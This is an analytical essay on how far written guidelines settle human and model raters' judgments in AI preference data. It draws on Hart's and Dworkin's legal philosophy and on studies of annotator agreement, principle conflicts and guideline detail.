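### How far better guidelines can go

Many comparisons must be easier than these examples. When one answer addresses the question and the other rambles about something else, any rater who has read the guidelines will pick the first. Hart warned against exaggerating how common hard cases are in law. He thought legal scholars enjoy them, but most of the time officials and ordinary people follow rules that need no fresh judgment.

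But Hart's reassurance may not fully apply to rater guidelines. He thought that rules work best for acts such as killing, where very few circumstances change the verdict. Where circumstances matter more, lawmakers set broad standards such as "due care" or a "fair rate" and let courts or agencies work out the details. With a fair rate, Hart expected the obvious cases to be extremes that rarely come up. "Helpful" and "harmless" look more like "fair" than like "killing". The two answers in a comparison also often come from the same model, so they may well be close in quality. Researchers have to count how often the stated principles fail to settle a comparison.

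A developer can also keep adding to its guidelines. A sentence allowing a chat model to name a common painkiller would settle the original ibuprofen pair, but raters would still have to interpret "common painkiller". It is unclear, for example, whether codeine counts in a country where pharmacies sell it without a prescription. Aspirin certainly counts, but it also increases the risk of bleeding, so a rater who followed the new sentence to the letter would accept advice that the developer wanted to prevent.

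Hart held that rules for interpreting other rules can reduce uncertainty but never eliminate it, because they cannot provide for their own interpretation. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 comparisons are undecided, and that a new rule settles 150 of them but its wording puts 10 previously decided comparisons in doubt. The developer still has 60 undecided comparisons, less than a third of the original number. The argument from open texture shows that the number will not reach zero and stay there, but writing better guidelines can still reduce it.

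Hart describes a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy still has to work out what to copy, including whether it matters which hand his father used or that he put the hat under the seat. He usually gets it right because he knows roughly what adults care about. Raters learn in much the same way from comparisons that staff have already labeled, and these examples work less well for raters who don't share the staff's sense of what matters.

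Hart thought that English court precedents had produced many rules as definite as any statute. The answers that OpenAI's researchers gave contractors in the chat room worked something like precedents. But a court gives reasons, and a higher court can correct it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares raters with judges and points out that training data has no built-in review of this kind. If a rater decides the deposit case and tells nobody, the next rater has only the same written guidelines to work from.

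### What kind of discretion raters have

Hart described a decision in the penumbra as "in effect a choice", though not necessarily an arbitrary one. His most prominent critic, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, thought this made judges sound freer than they are. *The Model of Rules* (Dworkin, 1967) separates three meanings of "discretion".

"Discretion" sometimes means only that applying a standard takes judgment. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has this kind of discretion, because experience is hard to measure. The word can also mean that nobody can overrule the decision, as with an umpire whose call is final. Dworkin called both of these weak senses. In the strong sense, the person is not bound by any standard the authority has set, like a sergeant who may pick any five men he likes.

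Dworkin accepted that judges have discretion in both weak senses but denied that they have it in the strong sense. He argued that legal principles still bind judges when the rules don't settle a case. He made famous an 1889 New York case in which a young man murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance. Read literally, the statute on wills entitled him to it, but the court refused on the principle that no one should profit from his own wrong. In Dworkin's view, judges in hard cases are looking for the right answer, even if they cannot prove they have found it. Roger Shiner thinks Hart's language and metaphors left him open to this attack.

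When the guidelines don't settle a case, a rater can be in the position of Dworkin's judge and still have a duty to ask what the developer would want, or what would serve the user as the developer intends. Being told to "use your best judgment" doesn't free raters to do what they like. A contractor who ranked every answer by whether it mentioned his favorite football team would be violating the instructions, though no sentence in them forbids this. This argument is a good reply for the instrument view, which already treats raters' judgment as delegated.

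Having the final word doesn't give a rater this kind of freedom either. Hart compared a court to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's rulings count even when they are wrong, but the scorer still has a duty to apply the scoring rule. If the score were whatever the scorer chose, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". A rater whose label goes into the training data unchecked is like a scorer whose rulings stand. The reward model learns from the label even if it is mistaken, but when the guidelines settle the case, a label that contradicts them is still a mistake.

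Dworkin's reply works best when there is already an answer for the rater to find. Judges have centuries of decisions and widely accepted principles to draw on. A rater who asks what the developer would want about painkillers assumes the developer has a preference, and if Hart is right about aims, it sometimes doesn't. Two conscientious raters could then ask the right question and reach opposite answers without either being wrong. Their answers would still have to be reasonable, but their duty to the developer would not determine which one to choose.

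Developers can also grant raters discretion in the strong sense. Asking raters which output they would rather receive comes close to telling the sergeant to pick any five men. Anthropic went further when it let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit.

### Razeghi's hermeneutic argument

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, applies hermeneutics, the theory of how people interpret texts, to AI training. He draws on the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that people work out what a principle demands by considering a particular case, rather than first settling its meaning and then applying it mechanically. Even a clearly stated principle can therefore leave open which facts matter, how broadly to read it, and how much weight to give it against other principles. Razeghi concludes that training a model on stated principles always includes a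 step of interpretation. His evidence comes from Buyl and colleagues, who found that in much of the preference data they examined, principles either conflicted or failed to favor one answer.

Hart would have accepted most of this. Razeghi adds that a label records that B is better than A but not why. One rater might choose the cautious ibuprofen answer because naming a drug seems dangerous, and another because its tone is kinder. Their labels would be identical, and nobody could recover their reasons from the dataset. Razeghi suggests keeping a record of reasons, as courts do, so that others can review how a rater or a model put one principle ahead of another.

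He goes too far when he writes that annotators "hold the real decision-making power". Elsewhere in the paper he notes that the missing judgment may come from the instructions to annotators, tie-breaking rules, the way a developer combines labels, or later stages of training. The developer controls most of these. His annotators can also be AI models, so the sentence is even weaker evidence for giving human raters a say. He also assumes that the text has a meaning that constrains annotators' judgment, because when they disagree even though all the principles favor the same answer, he suspects them of misreading or ignoring the text.

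The paper also contains a mathematical result about testing. A developer can test a model on a fixed set of answers, or it can let the model write its own. Razeghi shows that the average losses measured in the two tests can differ by at most

2 × L × TV

where L is the largest possible loss for one answer and TV is the total variation distance, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the two sets of answers differ. Suppose a model asks a clarifying question in 30% of its own replies, the fixed set contains no such replies, and everything else matches. TV is then 0.3. If the loss runs from 0 to 1, the formula allows a gap of up to 0.6. (For losses that are never negative the gap cannot actually exceed 0.3, so the bound is looser than it needs to be.) A test on fixed answers could therefore miss problems in the way the model uses clarifying questions.

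The warning is sensible, but it does not support the claim about interpretation. The formula holds for any two sets of answers, including those of a model that breaks a clear rule only when it writes for itself. Razeghi himself notes that the result is not meant to model interpretation.

His conclusion is therefore close to Hart's. People who apply general guidelines to enough cases will need discretion, at least in the sense of judgment, and no developer can write guidelines that remove that need completely. The argument doesn't establish whether raters need discretion for one comparison in a thousand or for half of them. It also doesn't establish who exercises it, since the person who settles the deposit case could be the rater, a researcher answering questions in a chat room, or whoever rewrites the guidelines the following week.

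## How often stated principles leave the choice to the rater

Buyl and colleagues tried to count the comparisons that written principles leave open. They took two preference datasets that human raters had already labeled and checked how many of the labels a list of 21 principles could have settled. The list favored a single answer in about half of the pairs in one dataset and about two fifths in the other. The remaining pairs needed further judgment. The raters had never seen the list, so these figures are easy to misread.

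### Sorting the pairs

Developers use both datasets to make models safer. Buyl and colleagues examined 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of the data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, and about 16,400 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University.

Neither dataset came with a full list of the principles behind it, so Buyl and colleagues used the 21 "seed" statements from Collective Constitutional AI. In that project, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chat model and vote on them. The statements include that the AI should be as helpful to the user as possible, that it shouldn't cause harm, and that it shouldn't act as if it is giving official professional advice.

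They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to apply the principles one at a time. Given a user's request and two answers, it picked the answer that followed the principle better, or neither if the principle was irrelevant or the answers were too close. Models sometimes favor whichever answer comes first, so the researchers repeated each comparison with the order reversed and discarded the few cases in which the result changed.

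With 21 verdicts for each pair, they could sort the pairs into three groups:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors an answer, and none favors the other.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favors each answer.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either answer.

The human label is used only after this sorting, in two measures. *Discretion arbitrariness* is the share of consensus pairs in which the rater chose the answer that the principles did not favor. *Principle supremacy* of principle X over principle Y is the share of pairs in which the rater chose the answer favored by X, among pairs where X and Y favor different answers.

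Here is an invented set of ten pairs, with three principles instead of 21. A dash means that the principle favors neither answer.

| Pair | Be helpful | Avoid harm | Avoid professional advice | Group | Rater's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – | – | Consensus | A |
| 2 | A | A | – | Consensus | A |
| 3 | – | B | B | Consensus | B |
| 4 | B | – | – | Consensus | A |
| 5 | B | B | – | Consensus | B |
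| 6 | A | B | B | Conflict | A |
| 7 | A | B | – | Conflict | B |
| 8 | B | A | – | Conflict | A |
| 9 | – | – | – | Indifference | A |
| 10 | – | – | – | Indifference | B |

The rater went against the consensus in one of five pairs (pair 4), so discretion arbitrariness is 20%. "Be helpful" and "avoid harm" favor different answers in pairs 6, 7 and 8. The rater sided with "avoid harm" in two of these three, so the supremacy of "avoid harm" over "be helpful" is 67%, and the reverse is 33%.

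Pair 6 could be the ibuprofen pair, where A names a painkiller and B only refers the user to a doctor. It is the only pair in which "avoid professional advice" conflicts with "be helpful", and the rater sided with helpfulness, so "avoid professional advice" has a supremacy of 0%. A percentage based on one conflict means very little, and Buyl and colleagues print the number of conflicts next to each supremacy figure.

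### What the counts were

| | Anthropic harmlessness data | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 50.7% | 39.1% |
| Conflict | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Indifference | 33.0% | 47.4% |
| Human labels against the consensus, as a share of consensus pairs | 28.9% | 14.4% |

Buyl and colleagues put the conflict share at 15–20%, which is slightly too high for the PKU data. The last row counts only consensus pairs. Out of all pairs, human raters went against a consensus in about 15% in the Anthropic data and 6% in the PKU data.

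In one of the real conflicts, a user with no work experience wanted to invent some to get a job as a lawyer. The human rater preferred an answer that asked whether the résumé was bad because the user hadn't done the things it claimed. The rejected answer offered to help fix it. GPT-4o rated the preferred answer better at avoiding professional advice and serving the common good, and the rejected answer more helpful and less threatening. Of two other models that Buyl and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same answer as the human rater and DeepSeek-V3 chose the other.

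The researchers ranked the principles by giving each one a weight, using the Bradley–Terry formula with principles in place of answers. In the Anthropic data, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked highest. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom, and no principle won all its conflicts.

Some of this ranking comes from the developer's question rather than the raters' values. Anthropic had asked the crowdworkers to judge harmfulness in this part of the data, so they had little reason to reward obedience. Buyl and colleagues make the same point.

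They also compared the human ranking with the rankings of models. Their measure, discretion discrepancy, is 0% when two rankings of the principles are identical and 100% when one reverses the other. Two reward models they trained on the Anthropic labels scored 14.3% and 20.5%. The chat models they trained with those reward models scored 71.2% and 43.9%, no closer to the human ranking than before the training. They inferred a chat model's priorities from its choices between two answers, and these may not match the priorities in what it writes for users. One chat model, Llama-3 8B, went against the consensus about two thirds of the time, which is worse than chance, so it may not have been able to do the task.

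Conflict pairs matter more to the dispute over raters' standing than their modest share of the dataset suggests. A rater who chooses between honesty about a résumé and helpfulness to an applicant is weighing things that people care about. Indifference pairs are more common, but the choice in many of them may depend only on tone or length. Buyl and colleagues call discretion in these pairs "unconstrained" because no principle on the list can explain the choice. If the constituent view depends on raters contributing considered judgments, the sixth of the dataset that falls under conflict supports it more strongly than the third that falls under indifference.

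### Disobedience to rules nobody had seen

*SEAS researchers expose hidden alignment discretion shaping AI behavior*, a summary of the study from Harvard's engineering school, states that annotators "often override what the written rules would suggest". This is misleading, because Buyl and colleagues chose the rules after the annotators had made their judgments. Anthropic's crowdworkers had a loose instruction to use their own idea of harm, and they could not have overridden 21 principles that were chosen later. For the same reason, they could not have misread or ignored the text, which is what Razeghi suspects.

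The word "arbitrariness" can also mislead because a rater may have reasons for going against the principles. The rater in pair 4 may have noticed that the more helpful answer got a date wrong, which none of the three principles covers. A consensus can also rest on one principle while the other 20 favor neither answer. This may be common, since every principle on the real list favored neither answer in more than half of the pairs. Raters may also have found some consensus pairs too close to call. If a rater flipped a coin for 30% of consensus pairs and followed the principles in the rest, discretion arbitrariness would be 15%, slightly more than the PKU figure, even though the rater had rejected no principle.

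The PKU raters had more detailed guidelines. They checked each answer against 19 categories of harm and had to rank an answer that was safe in every category as safer than one that wasn't. They went against the consensus half as often as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. The guidelines might be the reason, but the two datasets also contain different requests and answers.

Using GPT-4o as the judge is another difficulty, because applying even one principle takes judgment. When a user asked whether government officials face the same traffic rules as everyone else, GPT-4o judged that a brief "Yes, I think so" supported democracy better than a longer answer. Another reader might have considered democracy irrelevant to the question, which could have moved a similar pair from conflict to consensus. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that deciding whether an answer rejects cruelty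 can also require discretion.

When asked for its own preferences, GPT-4o went against the consensus in less than 1% of cases, which is unsurprising because the consensus came from its own judgments. On the Anthropic data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. Some of the human raters' disagreement with the consensus may therefore reflect how GPT-4o's judgments differ from everyone else's. The human rate of 28.9% is still much higher, but the human labels give a winner for every pair, including close ones where the models could decline to choose.

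The choice of principles also affects the counts. One of the 21 statements tells the AI to put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another tells it to put individual liberty above collective welfare. A pair to which both apply will almost certainly count as a conflict, whereas a developer writing guidelines would probably choose between them. The list contains nothing specific about length or layout, so a fuller set of guidelines could settle some of the pairs now counted as indifference. Buyl and colleagues expect that adding principles would reduce indifference but probably increase both conflict and consensus.

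The study is therefore good evidence that a short list of general principles leaves a large share of safety comparisons undecided, but it is a weak basis for estimating how often raters depart from guidelines they have read.

### Graders with the actual rulebook

Other researchers have used texts that developers wrote for their own models. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model does part of the rater's job by judging which of two answers better follows a written principle. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. They asked five openly available models whether answers in 1,000 ordinary conversations complied with each rule.

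For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five models disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those rules, in more than 85%. But unanimity among five models is hard to reach. If each model independently departed from the usual verdict only 13% of the time, all five would give that verdict in about half of the conversations (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50).

The two most disputed rules require an answer to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other things, and to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". A strict reader would fail a pancake recipe because it does neither, while a relaxed reader would pass it because the rules have nothing to do with pancakes. This probably explains much of the disagreement. Constitutional AI doesn't explicitly check whether a rule applies to the case, as He and colleagues point out. Anthropic originally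 worded the principles as comparisons between two answers, and turning them into pass-or-fail rules may have made the problem worse.

*SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from a written specification, uses a more recent grading prompt that requires the grader to decide whether a clause is relevant before judging whether the answer follows it. This makes the choice explicit but still leaves it to the grader.

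He and colleagues also tested whether the wording was to blame. They took one model and had it read each rule in 12 ways based on the methods judges use to interpret statutes, such as keeping narrowly to the words or reading broadly for the purpose. They measured disagreement among the 12 readings with entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of readings in which an answer is judged compliant. Entropy is 0 when all the readings agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average for the rule "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity" was 0.413, about the entropy of one dissenting reading among 12. After a second model rewrote the rule to require answers to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", the average fell to 0.033.

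The reader and the 12 methods were the same before and after, so the change in wording must account for the drop. But rewording can make a rule clearer by changing what it requires. Another rule originally required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the new version required only that answers not "promote or condone" them. The pancake recipe plainly passes the new version. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, yet opposing torture requires more than not condoning it. He et al. acknowledge that consistent judgments may still differ from what the rule's author intended.

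Telling all five models to use the same method of interpretation, without changing the rules, usually brought their verdicts closer together on the five rules where they had disagreed most. Someone still has to choose the method, and a narrow reading and a broad one can lead to opposite verdicts on the same answer.

### Three readers of OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a long public document that sets out specific rules and general principles for how the company wants its models to behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for places where the spec fails. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to trade one value against another. In one, a user about to face a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

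Three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then read the complete Model Spec and judged whether answers from OpenAI's models were compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, was 0.42. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 48% agreement. Zhang and colleagues traced many of the disagreements to different interpretations of the document's principles.

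Disagreement among the graders could greatly affect the verdicts. In the requests where OpenAI's models differed most from one another, most graders found fault with all five models' answers 9.7% of the time. When one grader's objection was enough, the figure was 49.4%. The requests were meant to be difficult, so neither figure applies to everyday use. In a random sample of the generated requests, which were already harder than ordinary ones, all five models passed 76.1% of the time.

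Zhang and colleagues found requests to which models gave very different answers that all complied with the Model Spec. For the board presentation, one model might write the paragraph with a mild qualification and another might explain why no honest person could promise such savings. If both answers comply, a document that only separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones doesn't help a rater choose the better one. A compliance test can therefore make a rulebook look more decisive than it is for a rater comparing two answers.

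### What disagreement and agreement reveal about a text

Grading models don't get tired or lose pay for working slowly. They also have no personal stake in the answers, such as a relative on blood thinners or membership in a group that an answer might insult. When several of them read the same document and reach different verdicts, haste and self-interest can't be the cause, so ambiguity in the text becomes a more likely one.

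Models can also disagree because they have different leanings. He and colleagues found that their five models tended to read rules broadly, to different degrees. In the Model Spec study, o3 was judging answers from its own company's models, including itself, so it may have had a stake in the results. A model can also make a mistake. The rewording experiment is therefore stronger evidence than a disagreement rate, because it changed the text and kept the same reader.

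Agreement among graders can also mislead. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) had models judge answers against individual statements from published rulebooks. One statement in OpenAI's Model Spec said that refusals should typically be a single sentence with a brief apology and no preaching. Ahmed and colleagues found this easy to judge, and in their example, all the graders approved GPT-4.1's short refusal and rejected longer ones from Claude and Gemini.

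Another statement told the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. In one test, the graders marked down every selected model for explaining how to perform CPR. Their verdicts fit the statement's wording, but the CPR instructions could have saved a life. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording, and the problem is the same as in Fuller's example of the truck on a pedestal. A rater who approved the CPR answer because it served the statement's purpose would have disagreed with all the graders and probably given OpenAI what it wanted.

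## What happens to labels when the guidelines change

Grading models can show that guidelines can be read in several ways, but not how human raters respond when a developer changes them. Testing that requires giving comparable raters the same kind of items with different instructions. Few researchers have done this, and most of them studied hate speech or document review rather than chat answers.

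### Two hundred tweets and three sets of instructions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the distinction between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines that Kirk and colleagues later applied to chat models. Under descriptive guidelines, raters give their own beliefs, so disagreement is part of the result, as in a survey. Under prescriptive guidelines, all raters apply one specified belief, so disagreement means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. Röttger and colleagues considered neither approach better, but they thought a developer should choose one, because otherwise the dataset is neither a survey of opinion nor a consistent application of a single rule.

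To illustrate the contrast, they recruited 60 people in the United Kingdom through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly divided them into three groups of 20. Everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

- The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and ignored what other people might think.
- The prescriptive group decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. Its instructions linked to detailed guidelines and asked raters to disregard their own feelings.
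- The control group answered the same question about criteria, but had only a one-sentence definition. A post counted as hate speech if it was abusive and targeted a protected group, or targeted people for belonging to one.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

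If three of the 20 raters dissented on every post, agreement would be roughly 73.9%. If one rater dissented on about six posts in ten and none did on the rest, it would be 93.7%. The two low kappas look worse than the percentages because the labels were unevenly distributed. Judging by the figures, one label made up about four fifths of the answers in those groups, so raters would have agreed on about two thirds of the posts by chance.

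The control group's result matters most for the dispute about raters. Its members were given criteria and asked to apply them, yet they agreed with each other no more than people who were reporting their feelings. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts divided their members. Röttger and colleagues infer that raters with little instruction fall back on their own views. If so, the constituent view correctly describes what happens under brief guidelines, but a developer can prevent most of it by writing longer ones, as the instrument view holds.

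The experiment probably overstates how much guidelines would help with ordinary material. The researchers used only posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one, so there was more disagreement for the guidelines to remove. The prescriptive and control groups also differed in more than the length of their guidelines, since only the prescriptive group read the sentence about disregarding personal feelings. That sentence alone is unlikely to have raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78, but it may have contributed.

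### Why a definition can do less than a rulebook

An earlier experiment also found that a short definition did not consistently raise agreement. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, asked 56 people about 20 German tweets on the refugee crisis. They showed 25 of the people, chosen at random, Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, and gave the other 31 no definition. Agreement ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across both groups and all the questions, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. The researchers, who knew the published definitions well, had reached only 0.38 on a larger set of tweets.

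Open texture may explain this, because a definition such as "abusive and targeted against a protected group" replaces one disputed word with several. Ross and colleagues give the example of "the refugees will live off our money", a sweeping and perhaps unfair remark. A rater who can't decide whether it is hate speech will have just as much trouble deciding whether it is abusive.

New guidelines can settle recurring cases with a single rule. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) describes how a team building a German hate speech dataset revised its guidelines after the first round. The new version counted migrant groups as protected only if they had a history of marginalization or discrimination in German-speaking countries. It also classified vague calls for violence as hate speech if the language suggested a marginalized target, even an unnamed one. An expert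 then adjusted the first-round labels, group by group, to match the new guidelines, so a rater's label could change even if the rater's opinion hadn't.

More recent work on other subjects has produced similar results. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the text labeling from 14 political science papers with human coders and 13 language models. Clarifying an underspecified codebook (political scientists' term for guidelines) reduced disagreement among the human coders and among the more capable models. The models also disagreed most about the texts that divided the human coders, which suggests that ambiguity made labeling harder for both.

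Some disagreement remains even when the rules are very specific. For *HateModerate* (2023), annotators checked whether a post matched one named rule from a platform's hate speech policy, using examples of false matches as a guide. Their alpha was 0.521. But someone had already picked out each post as a match, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those of Ross and Röttger.

Guidelines can also look more complete to the people who write them than they are. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) notes that experts with underspecified guidelines rely on tacit criteria that the text doesn't fully capture. A one-page guide may therefore work well among colleagues with the same training but fail when the developer gives it to a new team. The colleagues' agreement would then be poor evidence that the guide itself had determined their labels.

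### Agreeing with one another and agreeing with the developer

Suppose a developer adds the sentence "Be cautious about medication" to its guidelines. The developer wants warnings and would still choose ibuprofen answer A, which warns about bleeding and names another painkiller. Raters take the sentence to mean that a chat model should send every patient to a doctor, so each picks answer B 95% of the time. If they choose independently, any two raters will agree about 90% of the time, but each will match the developer only 5% of the time.

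Raters who agree closely with the developer must also agree with one another to some extent. When there are two labels and two raters each match the developer on 90% of items, they can disagree with each other on at most 20%. A developer that wants raters to extend its own judgment therefore needs them to agree with one another, but their agreement doesn't prove that they are applying its judgment. Röttger and colleagues reported only how far raters agreed with one another. They concluded that detailed guidelines can get people to apply a specified belief, which is probably right, but their figures would be the same if all 20 raters had misread the guidelines in the same way.

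Webber (2012), in *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, measured both kinds of agreement in the search for relevant documents in American lawsuits. In these searches, a senior lawyer decides what counts as relevant and junior lawyers review the documents. Webber treats any departure from the senior lawyer's view as an error rather than a difference of opinion, which is the instrument view applied to a law firm. He had two high school interns judge whether documents were relevant to a request about destroying or keeping records. They had a one-sentence description of the topic for one batch, and five pages of guidelines with examples, written by the lawyer, for another. At the end, the interns reviewed documents from both batches again, together.

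| Cohen's kappa | Topic sentence | Five-page guidelines | Joint review, first batch | Joint review, second batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| First student with the lawyer | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Second student with the lawyer | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The longer guidelines made no significant difference to either kind of agreement. Discussion greatly increased the students' agreement with each other, but afterward neither agreed with the lawyer more than the second student had with only the topic sentence. Webber suspected that the first student had moved toward the second student's view. A developer who looked only at the students' 0.99 agreement with each other would have thought the guidelines were working almost perfectly.

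An experiment with two students and one topic can't establish much about guidelines in general. Most of the documents were also hard cases whose original labels somebody had appealed. Webber sized the experiment to detect a change in kappa of about 0.23, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. He had expected the detailed guidelines to help. When they didn't, he guessed that nobody can fully put a conception of relevance into writing, or that people can't keep so many instructions in mind.

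His result is not typical of all such work. In *Identifying Re-finding Difficulty from User Query Logs*, Sadeghi, Blanco and colleagues asked 12 assessors to read records of web searches and identify people who were struggling to find a page again. Assessors with more detailed guidelines agreed significantly more, and the highest agreement was 78.9%.

Studies that combine training with discussion are harder to interpret. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) followed four pairs of annotators who labeled posts from Myanmar. Average agreement within the pairs rose from 68.75% to 93% over four rounds, during which the project encouraged them to discuss their disagreements. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and agreement could also have risen because each pair settled on its own standard. The project had recruited these people for their knowledge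 of Myanmar's politics, and it may have lost some of that knowledge if one member of a pair gave way too easily.

Ross's experiment found the opposite. Answers moved toward the rule, but raters agreed no better. People who had seen Twitter's rule wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% among those who hadn't. They also gave different answers to "Is this hate speech?" and "Should Twitter ban it?" in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues took this as a sign that people had partly adjusted their own opinions to the definition. But Twitter had worded its definition as a prohibition, so participants who found that a tweet broke the rule may instead have thought it odd to say that Twitter should allow it. Either way, seeing the definition changed how participants answered a question about their own opinion.

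Razeghi proposes recording the reasons behind labels. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) makes a similar but simpler proposal, to store the relevant guidelines with each label. Storing the guidelines would help distinguish a rater who applied a rule from one who happened to reach the same verdict without it.

### What raters copy from examples

Long guidelines usually contain worked examples, and raters can learn things from them that the developer never meant to teach. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied the instructions for 14 datasets used to test how well models understand language. Crowdworkers had written the test items, mostly questions, after reading a few samples. On average, the most common word pattern in a dataset's samples appeared in about 73% of those samples and about 61% of the items the crowdworkers wrote.

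For one dataset, crowdworkers had to write questions about the duration of events. All three sample questions used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the questions in the data, though people can also ask "for how much time" or "what is the duration". For another, 36% of the sample questions asked for the name of a person or thing, compared with nearly 60% of the questions crowdworkers wrote.

"How long" is also the natural way to ask about duration, so the researchers ran a small experiment. Ten graduate students wrote questions for these two tasks, with or without sample questions. With samples, the share of duration questions that used "how long" rose from 38% to 68%, and the share of questions in the other task that used "What is the name" rose from 8% to 32%. The students who saw no samples also used about twice as many different patterns. Ten participants are few, but the effect was large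 in both tasks. Some of the pattern comes from the task itself, since 38% of the duration questions used "how long" even without samples.

Models pick up these habits too. When Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions that followed the pattern, a smaller model scored about 25% lower on average on questions that didn't follow it, and a larger one about 8% lower. Training on all the questions reduced the gaps to about 7% and 3%. The researchers worried that such models learn the dataset creator's instructions rather than the task.

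Neither view of raters describes this well. The developer's text strongly constrained the crowdworkers, but nobody had decided that the data should be full of "how long" questions, and the crowdworkers weren't expressing an opinion about how to ask questions. InstructGPT's hedging may have had a similar origin.

Parmar's crowdworkers wrote text, so the finding applies most directly to contractors who write sample answers for the first round of training. Raters who compare answers might behave the same way. For example, if the better answer in every worked example is the longer one, raters could conclude that length counts. This is plausible, but Parmar and colleagues did not test it.

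Examples can also fail to help raters. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave seven graduate students 60 pieces of reasoning that a language model had written after a harmful request, and asked them to predict whether the model's final answer would be safe. One group could study 100 labeled examples first, while the other had only instructions and an overview of how models refuse requests. The students with examples agreed less with one another (Fleiss' kappa of 0.290 against 0.502) and were correct slightly less often (76% against 78%).

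These results do not show that training makes raters less consistent. The seven students were split into two groups, so one group had at most three members, and a single unusual student could account for the difference in kappa. The difference in accuracy is much smaller than the variation among students. The task also differed from ordinary rating because there was no guideline to apply. The correct label depended on what the model did next, and its reasoning was often a poor indicator of that.

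Interviews with the students suggest what went wrong. One hadn't gone back to the examples because the task seemed intuitive, while another spent more than an hour on them without finding a consistent strategy. Others relied on superficial features, such as the length of the reasoning or words like "illegal", and Chan and colleagues suspected that the examples had led students to do this. If a developer supplies examples without a rule, raters have to guess what the examples have in common, and their guesses may differ.

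### The missing experiment on chat answers

The best evidence is on hate speech. For document review, Webber found no clear benefit from detailed guidelines, and the evidence on style comes from people writing questions. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which human raters judged the accuracy or helpfulness of the same chat answers under shorter and longer guidelines.

Comparing existing projects is a poor substitute. OpenAI reported a higher agreement rate for its InstructGPT contractors than Anthropic did for its more loosely instructed crowdworkers. But OpenAI compared contractors with one another, Anthropic compared crowdworkers with researchers, and the two groups judged different answers. Kirk and colleagues mention a Baidu chatbot project in which raters had precise definitions of coherence, informativeness, safety and engagingness, and still agreed poorly. The project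 had no second group working from vaguer definitions, so nobody can tell how much the precise ones helped.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) points out that two popular safety datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, provide "safe" and "unsafe" labels without detailed annotation guidelines. Outsiders can't tell from such data how closely the labels followed written guidelines.

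Some researchers have varied the guidelines for machine raters. *AIR* (2025) had a language model label preference data with no guidelines, basic scoring instructions, or detailed questions written for each request. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) found that language models labeled text substantially better on every dataset tested when given the guidelines written for human annotators. This is evidence that the guidelines contain usable information, but the result may not apply to people, who may skim a document that a model processes in full.

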